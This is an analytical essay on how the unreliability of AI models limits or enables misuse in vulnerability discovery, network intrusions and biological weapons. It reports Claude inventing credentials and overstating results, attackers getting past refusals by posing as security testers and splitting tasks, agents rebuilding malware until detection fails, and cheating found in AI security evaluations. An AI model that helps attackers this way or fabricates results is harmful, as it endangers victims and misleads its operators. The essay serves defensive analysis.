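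When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, it found the flaw once in 100 runs. But the other runs found a similar vulnerability that he hadn't known about, and he put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. With a success rate of 8%, 36 runs give a 95% chance of finding a flaw at least once, while a rate of 1% requires about 300. Heelan went through the output himself, but he remarked that with a way to verify the results, it wouldn't matter if 99% were nonsense.

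Google built such checks into Big Sleep, an AI agent that found an exploitable vulnerability in the database program SQLite. According to the security blogger bulutmf, automatic testing tools and human reviewers checked the agent's claims. For the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers planted vulnerabilities in real software. The competitors' automated systems found 54 of them and fixed 43. DARPA, the US military research agency that ran the contest, put the average cost at about $152 per task.

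AI helped find far more vulnerabilities in 2026 than in earlier years. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month.

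Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By 2 November, its models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real.

That 94% includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the share of candidates worth a maintainer's time is lower. The firms also don't review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes the flaws that look most serious. By May, the firms had confirmed 91% of the candidates that the model rated as serious, but agreed that only 62% were serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the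 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. He found that 1,654 were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419, together 28% of the ledger.

In October 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities, and AI agents proposed 2,308 flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724, or 75%. The agents then wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI put the cost of the run at $1,213,430, or $1,279 per exploited flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*.

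The October run cost $526 per candidate. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has paid $20,000 for a single exploit of this kind. At that price, the run would break even if 2.6% of candidates led to a distinct exploit, and 41% did. No contest would buy 948 exploits at full price, but at a tenth of that price the break-even rate would still be only 26%.

OpenAI's checks were sometimes wrong too. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of them used a different flaw from the one the agent was meant to test. A defender might therefore fix the wrong flaw and leave the other open, whereas an attacker gets full control of the machine either way. The checks may also have discarded real flaws. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that wrong analysis by the model accounted for only 3% of the findings that the agents could not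 reproduce.

### The reports curl had to check

All these companies checked at least some of their candidate vulnerabilities before passing them on. Many people who use AI to look for vulnerabilities pass on candidates without checking them, so the software's maintainers have to check them instead.

curl is a free tool for transferring data, with billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. From 2019 it offered a bounty for vulnerabilities, and it paid over $90,000 for 81 of them, according to Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026). That is about $1,100 each. If someone spends $5 on an AI-written report, he breaks even when one report in 220 earns the average reward. He has no reason to check his reports first, because the maintainers will do so at no charge.

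Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that curl's seven-person security team was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Only about 5% of that year's reports were valid, and reviewing each report, valid or not, took three or four people between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report and one in 20 is valid, the team spends 60 person-hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability.

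Some of the reports were made up. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October 2026, Stenberg dissects one that described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. In January 2026 the team received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none of the reports received since New Year, including these seven, described a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). curl ended the bounty at the end of the month to remove the incentive to send poor reports.

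The invented reports became rare, but the total kept rising. By October, most reports were well written and technically accurate, and many were valuable, but they were often wrong about whether a bug was a security problem. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the curl release scheduled for 14 October. Ten days later, the team had confirmed 13 more vulnerabilities and was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to his weekly newsletter.

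Ending curl's bounty may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but better AI models probably explain more of the change. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list changed in a similar way, although curl's bounty did not affect them. According to a summary on daily.dev, they rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and most are now legitimate.

Good reports can take even longer to assess than bad ones. On 5 November, Anthropic's automatic scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, each with code to reproduce it and many with a suggested fix (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the others as low. When Infosecurity Magazine reported on them, Stenberg had analysed 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities.

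The code that came with each report can prove that curl misbehaves. The maintainers still have to work out whether an attacker could cause that behaviour in a program that uses curl, which depends on how thousands of other people have written their software. An attacker only needs to know whether his exploit works on the kind of system he wants to enter, and he can test it by setting one up.

To cope with the volume of reports, curl has handled those of low and medium severity in public since 26 October, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. This lets outsiders help assess the reports, but it also lets attackers read about minor flaws before a fix is ready.

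### Fixing takes longer than finding

Defenders and attackers can both search for flaws with an unreliable tool, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. How quickly that happens depends heavily on who maintains the code.

| Code | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, maintained by Mozilla | 271 found | 271 |
| Open-source projects, serious flaws, May 2026 | 530 reported | 75 (14%) |
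| Open-source projects, all flaws, 22 May 2026 | 1,596 reported | 97 (6%) |
| Open-source projects, all flaws, 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 (12%) |

Anthropic published all these figures, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the totals for 22 May. Mozilla could fix its own code as soon as it found a flaw. Companies that used a public Claude model to search their own code patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. But volunteers have to deal with strangers' reports in their spare time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

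In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the low number of fixes. He called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had given three explanations for the low number: maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a finder publishes a flaw, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded.

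The 90-day period can no longer explain the figures, because it ran out in August for everything that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 fixes counted by November had gone to those 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. Unannounced fixes could account for some of the rest, but Garrity found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the public ledger, and only 15 of those had been marked since September. Given what happened at curl, the most plausible explanation is that maintainers are overloaded.

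Writing a fix is often easier than making sure that it works and breaks nothing else. Stenberg says the writing is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability, and OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for each of the 948 flaws they exploited. But while reading o3's reports, Heelan discovered that the fix he had proposed for a vulnerability he had found himself was inadequate. o3 made the same mistake in some reports and explained in others why the fix would fail. An attacker can try ten candidate exploits and use whichever works, but a maintainer with ten candidate fixes has to choose one, and a bad choice could disrupt everyone who installs it.

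Users then have to install the fix, and attackers may not leave them much time. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in the email server SmarterMail two days after its makers released a fix in January 2026, according to a headline in Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026). On 6 November, Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a flaw in some installations of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. The following week, Hackaday reported that on 9 November the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and given federal agencies three days to install the fix.

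Fixes can take longer than that just to reach users. The Linux kernel's developers fixed a serious flaw in mid-October, but two widely used versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. Someone was already scanning the internet, apparently for machines with the flaw. In another case, attackers used a flaw in Cisco's networking software for months before Cisco disclosed and patched it, as Tux Machines noted in June. These cases made the news because they went badly, so they don't show how long attackers usually take.

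An attacker who will accept any target needs only one system that hasn't been updated. If a million servers have a flaw and 99% of their owners install the fix in time, he still has 10,000 to choose from. But if he wants to enter one particular company, the chance that its server is still vulnerable is only 1%.

### The precedent of automated bug finders

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI bug-hunting to follow the same path as fuzzers, which came to be used mainly for defence. They say that organizations working on defence largely paid for such tools. They accept that language models are a real improvement, but see them as an addition to decades of powerful tools.

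Evidence from 2026 partly supports them. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with around 1,200 in all of 2025, and Hackaday credits AI tools with much of the increase. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the international catalogue this year, only about 200 appeared on CISA's list of exploited ones, so defenders are finding far more flaws than attackers are known to use. However, the list includes only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited, and attackers can use a single flaw against thousands of organizations.

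The newest models can also work out whether a crash leads to an exploit, which a person has to do when a fuzzer produces the crash. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, point out that this work required rare skills and a lot of time, so attackers concentrated on valuable targets or widely used software. They expect AI agents to make obscure software worth attacking too, because an attacker who tries thousands of targets can profit even if very few attacks succeed. OpenAI's 948 exploits show that the cost of this work has fallen sharply. But a well-funded company produced them with a model it had not released, so they don't show that ordinary criminals can do the same yet.

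Whether defenders gain more than attackers also depends on how often their tools find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and its maintainers find and fix 90 of them. If an attacker's tool has a 10% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, independently of the others and of what the maintainers found, it has a 65% chance of finding at least one. But if the two tools tend to find the same flaws, the ten the maintainers missed are also hard for the attacker to find, and a thorough search by the maintainers protects the program well.

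There is good evidence that different searchers often find the same flaws. OpenSSH's developers have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. By the time OpenAI finished analysing the 948 flaws it had found in Linux, ten days after the search began, 403 of them already had a fix, had one on the way, or were under public discussion. Other people had apparently found most of these 403 too.

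This overlap helps defenders only once users have installed the fixes. Until then, an attacker with a similar model may already know about any flaw defenders have found. Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start, but in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That is enough time for Mozilla, which fixes its own code and can send updates to its users. Maintainers who have fixed 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them would need much more time or help.

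The precedent therefore fits large software companies better than volunteer projects or organizations that are slow to update. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they want governments to invest in protecting them. Their recommendations include bug bounties that cover more than technology companies' products.

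A new bounty could attract the same flood of reports as curl's, unless it charged people for bad ones. If curl had required a $100 deposit and returned it only for valid reports, someone who spent $5 on each report would have needed almost 9% of them to be valid to break even, instead of 0.45%. At the 5% success rate that curl saw in 2025, they would have lost money on average. But a deposit would also deter honest researchers who had found a real problem but weren't sure it counted as a vulnerability.

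## Network intrusions of many steps

A working exploit often gets an attacker into only one machine. To steal a company's customer records, the attacker may have to explore the network, collect passwords, reach other machines, find the records and copy them out. Even an AI agent that rarely fails at a single step is likely to fail somewhere in a long enough series of steps. Such failures might therefore protect companies from an agent that is good enough for fraud or finding software flaws.

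### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to GTG-1002, its name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, or about one target in six if a handful means five.

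Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace and volume of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage from them. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

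Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. So the operators had to check every claimed result carefully, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A hypothetical example shows how much work such checks can save. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the agent always reports success but is right only half the time. If nobody checks until the end, only one attempt in 16 succeeds at all four stages, so a complete intrusion takes an average of 64 stages of work. If a person checks each stage and has the agent redo any that failed, the average is eight. False claims of success therefore make it hard for an agent to work alone, but a person can overcome much of the problem in little time if the agent can retry each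 stage.

Outsiders have few ways to confirm Anthropic's account. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, says unnamed researchers urge caution because independent validation is limited. Their caution is reasonable, because Anthropic's report identifies no victims and lists no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic also sells the model and uses the report to recommend AI for defence. The same problem affects Bengio and colleagues' statement that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations, which relies on AI companies' own analyses. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results is easier to believe than the rest of its account, because the company had no obvious reason to make it up.

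### A simulated attack of 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated corporate network where it can count every failure. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each run ends when the model completes the attack or has used 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

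Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Completed runs | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
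| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. AISI at first reported two completions for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but a difference of one run is very little evidence of a different success rate.

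In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI and its US counterpart later found in a joint assessment that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

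The simulation is easier than a real attack. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is defending the network, there is no defensive software, and the model loses nothing by taking actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it has access. AISI plans to add active defences, but no post on its blog up to 26 October 2026 announced results from a defended network. It also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect flaws in a test.

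### Why the number of steps is misleading

If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model would need to get each step right 96.3% of the time to complete three runs in ten, and 98.4% of the time to complete six in ten. But the results don't fit these assumptions well. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so under these assumptions it would complete the whole attack in about 22% of runs. It completed none of its ten, which would happen by chance only about one time in 12.

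More likely, a few hard steps stop most runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on industrial equipment. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The earlier version of Mythos Preview could not complete it, and the newer version completed it in three runs out of ten, half as often as it completed the 32-step attack. The difficulty of the hardest steps can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

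An attacker can also try many versions of a step at once. An attacker with ten stolen passwords, for example, needs only one of them to work. Suppose an agent succeeds on only 20% of its tries but can make ten independent tries at each step. It then gets past each step 89% of the time and completes 20 steps about 10% of the time. With a single try per step, it would complete all 20 about once in 100 trillion runs.

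This works only if the agent can recognize success. In a network intrusion it usually can, because a password either opens an account or doesn't. In the 2025 campaign, the agent could tell from the targets' systems whether an exploit had worked. It is harder for the agent to tell whether a stolen document is worth anything, and one mistake Anthropic describes was treating public information as secret.

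If an intrusion fails, the attacker can try another target. The agent with a 10% chance of completing the 20 steps would break into an average of three out of 30 targets, and it would have a 96% chance of breaking into at least one if the results are independent.

Repeating a whole attack is also cheap. A full run of AISI's simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $85 per run, a model that completed three runs in ten would cost about $280 per successful attack. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs wouldn't help if it failed at the same hard step every time.

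### What happens when someone is watching

All these advantages depend on the attacker being able to fail without consequences. In a defended network, each failed try might alert someone who throws him out. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds and a the chance that a failed try ends the intrusion. With up to ten tries, the agent gets past a step with probability

p(1 − r^10)/(1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − a).

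The table compares the agent that succeeds on 20% of its tries with one that succeeds on 80%. Both need to complete 20 steps.

| Chance that a failed try ends the intrusion | 20% agent, one target | 20% agent, at least one of 30 targets | 80% agent, one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 96% | 100% |
| 1% | 6% | 84% | 95% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 19% | 78% |
| 10% | 0.06% | 2% | 61% |

In an undefended network, the better agent is about ten times as likely as the weaker one to complete the attack. If each failed try has a 5% chance of ending the intrusion, the better agent is more than 100 times as likely to succeed. The gap widens because the weaker agent makes about 56 failed tries during a successful attack on an undefended network, compared with five for the better agent, and each failure gives a defender another chance to notice. Compounding errors therefore protect a well-monitored network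 far better than an unmonitored one. AISI's results come only from undefended networks, where this protection is weakest.

False beliefs also hinder an attack more when the network is defended. An agent that wrongly thinks a password works may try it on one machine after another. In AISI's simulation, this only uses up tokens, but in a real network each rejected login could set off an alarm.

An alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, as the security blogger bulutmf points out in *Why AI's current weaknesses help offense first*. If a company lets software respond automatically, a mistake could disconnect the wrong machine or interrupt normal work. A company that ignores most alarms to avoid these problems may be much closer to the table's second row than to its last.

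Attackers can also make their failures less visible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products could detect its malicious software. If a product could, the agents rebuilt the software until the product no longer detected it. The group could then use the new version in live operations. Defenders may still notice what the intruder does inside the network, even if they don't detect the software.

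The company that runs the AI model may notice an attack even if the victim doesn't. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because of its sustained activity, and banned the accounts over the following ten days. An attacker who makes thousands of attempts through a company's model gives the company a chance to spot him each time. He can avoid this by running an open-weight model on his own computers, but AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

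### Whether attackers will use unreliable AI

Some people expect attackers to make little use of AI agents. They argue that attacks often require stealth, discipline and tools that work under difficult conditions, so attackers will be reluctant to depend on a system that is unpredictable, expensive or likely to fail. AI might then remain a specialist tool. Zhuo and colleagues discuss this view but disagree with it. They cite a 2015 paper by Rid and Buchanan for it, but that paper is too old to be evidence about today's agents.

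They reply that attackers tend to adopt automation quickly once it saves enough money, even if it works badly. They say that many phishing kits and exploit tools were unreliable at first but still made money at scale. AI can also help an attacker without replacing him. If it only finds targets or sorts stolen data, he can attack more organizations with the same staff.

The attacker they have in mind is a criminal who wants the most profit from many victims. They go further and write that failures and false claims by the AI "do not meaningfully constrain" what he can achieve. That is plausible for someone who can always move on to the next victim, but less so for a spy who needs one ministry's files.

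Evidence from 2026 shows that many attackers use AI agents, but mostly for work where a failure does them little harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Four fifths used Claude Code, and 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

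These figures fit the idea that attackers avoid unreliable AI where a mistake could expose them. If a malicious program doesn't run, or an exploit fails in a test on the attacker's own computer, nobody else sees the failure. But the pattern may have other causes. Claude may refuse more often when a request clearly involves a live victim, and many of these people may never have got into a network. The data also can't show how many attackers avoid AI altogether, because they include only people Anthropic caught using Claude.

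The pattern may also be changing. Guru and colleagues scored each account by how much AI had helped and how much harm could follow. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They say better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more requests for work inside networks, including from people with little skill.

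Anthropic's September 2026 report also covers cases from the following months. For three of these cases, it gives a number of targets that can be compared with the number in the 2025 campaign.

| Attacker | Organizations targeted | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | "A handful" of intrusions |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | Internal access to at least 14 |
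| Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 | Three breaches described |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies | Main goal not reached |

These attackers evidently thought AI was worth using even though they failed to breach many of their targets. But their success rates aren't typical, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found. The rates also measure something different from AISI's completed runs, since an attacker can get into an organization's systems without taking over its whole network.

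In other cases, AI-assisted attackers have completed long intrusions against real companies. One group of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic doesn't report how many other companies these attackers tried and failed to enter, so a success rate can't be calculated from these cases.

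The attackers also built checks for the AI's mistakes into their operations, as mathematicians and programmers do. The Russian-speaking criminal's system retested each reported way in before adding it to his results. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from several AI models. The Chinese-speaking group tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the products it wanted to attack. Zhuo and colleagues are therefore right that unreliability hasn't stopped attackers from adopting AI, but they understate how much it affects the way attackers work.

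People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step. So an attack's degree of automation is not a good measure of the harm it does.

Some attackers didn't pay for their failed attempts. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, which charge the use of an AI model to someone else's account. This reduces the attacker's cost per attempt, c in the break-even formula, to almost nothing. It also makes the activity look like the key owner's, so it is harder to work out who is responsible.

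The Russian-speaking criminal's case shows that easy, repeated attempts stop helping when an attacker cannot switch to an easier victim. He found one method that worked and repeated it against about 30 AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. But he wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and the more than a dozen routes he tried all failed.

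## Biological weapons

Of all the harmful uses of AI, making biological weapons seems to need reliability most. Someone making one may spend weeks on a single step and still not know whether it has succeeded, whereas an intruder who tries a stolen password learns within seconds whether it works and can then try another.

The terms of the break-even formula show why. Each attempt takes equipment, materials and months of work, so few people could make more than a handful. A failure can do more than waste those resources, because an accident could injure the builder and a suspicious purchase could bring the police. Checking is even harder, because nobody can cheaply and safely confirm that a biological weapon would work, whereas a hacker can run an exploit on his own copy of the target's software.

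Generate and verify works in biology when the test is harmless. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August 2026 that AI had helped compose complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Researchers can test these designs on bacteria, but there is no equivalent harmless test for a weapon meant for people.

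Much laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people get from practice rather than reading. An AI system that gives advice in text can't feel what the user's hands are doing. If an experiment fails, a beginner may not know whether the advice was wrong or he followed it badly, so he may not know what to change.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failed programme

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the Japanese cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive by a non-state group yet uncovered. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

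In the early 1990s the cult worked on two biological agents, produced hundreds of tonnes of material and released it at targets that included an airport and the Japanese parliament. As far as anyone knows, the releases harmed nobody. The cult went ahead with them even though it had good reason to expect this result, because test animals and members who accidentally exposed themselves had stayed healthy.

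Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained anything capable of causing harm. It had avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace a purchase after an attack. He also thinks that any one of several other problems would have been enough to make the programme fail.

Fear of the police set back the cult's weapons work more than police action did. In 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing about the weapons. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Later, neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's best-known attack. A visible failure helps defenders only if someone investigates it, as with alarms on a computer network.

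That attack used a chemical weapon. The cult had been developing chemical agents alongside biological ones, and relied on them more as its biological efforts failed. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) is a study of the cult based on interviews with former leaders, led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig. At its launch, he said "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

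The difficulty of biology prevented one kind of attack, but it did not stop the attackers. A group that can't make one weapon may turn to another that needs less skill.

It is hard to know how far the failure of one strange cult, Aum Shinrikyo, generalizes to other groups. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes the failure as evidence that mass-casualty bioterrorism is harder than people often claim, but he also blames the cult's paranoid, fantasy-prone atmosphere, in which sound scientific judgement was unlikely. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that other groups may be less inept. According to the summary reprinted in Wittes' *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), the study by Danzig and colleagues notes that the cult persisted through many failures and sometimes succeeded, and therefore treats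 a group's failed attempts as more of a warning than a comfort.

According to the same summary, the cult's leaders did most of the key work themselves to keep it secret, which cut them off from people with the skills they lacked. An AI adviser would give such a group some outside expertise without letting an outsider into the secret. Several people who work on biological risk cite Aum as the kind of group that AI might help, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

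### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. All participants received four hours of training in using language models but none in biology.

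The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks. The table compares the result with what the researchers and a group of forecasters had expected. It also shows the results for growing cells, one of those three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
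|---|---|---|
| Completed the three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| The researchers' assumption before the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| The forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main question is one person, which is almost no evidence of whether AI helps or hinders. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

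Other results favour AI slightly. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and learned to grow cells about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made people somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the main results proved inconclusive, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

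Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show what text can only describe. Over the weeks, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

The trial was in some ways much easier than making a weapon. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into one continuous project. They could retry a task as often as time allowed. For one task, a testing service told them within a day whether what they had made was correct, a kind of check that a weapon builder lacks. About 94% of the participants still failed to complete the central tasks. But nine beginners, five of them without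 AI, completed them in eight weeks, so inexperience doesn't rule out success.

### What newer models may change

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models to learn why AI had helped so little. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

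Better models should help beginners if wrong advice caused the failures, but may not help much if the cause was that text can't teach manual skill. The new analysis suggests that wrong advice was at least part of the problem. However, it was not a new trial and can't show how many people would have succeeded with the better advice.

SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but very few of those people also completed the other central tasks.

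AI has helped beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, gave beginners biology questions and computer exercises. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a long-answer virology test, however, beginners with access to the models did no better than people who had only the internet. None of this work involved a laboratory, so it can't show whether a beginner could act on a correct answer.

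AI companies have to judge the danger before they release a model, usually without a laboratory trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.

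Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reported the same CB-1 and CB-2 conclusions for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

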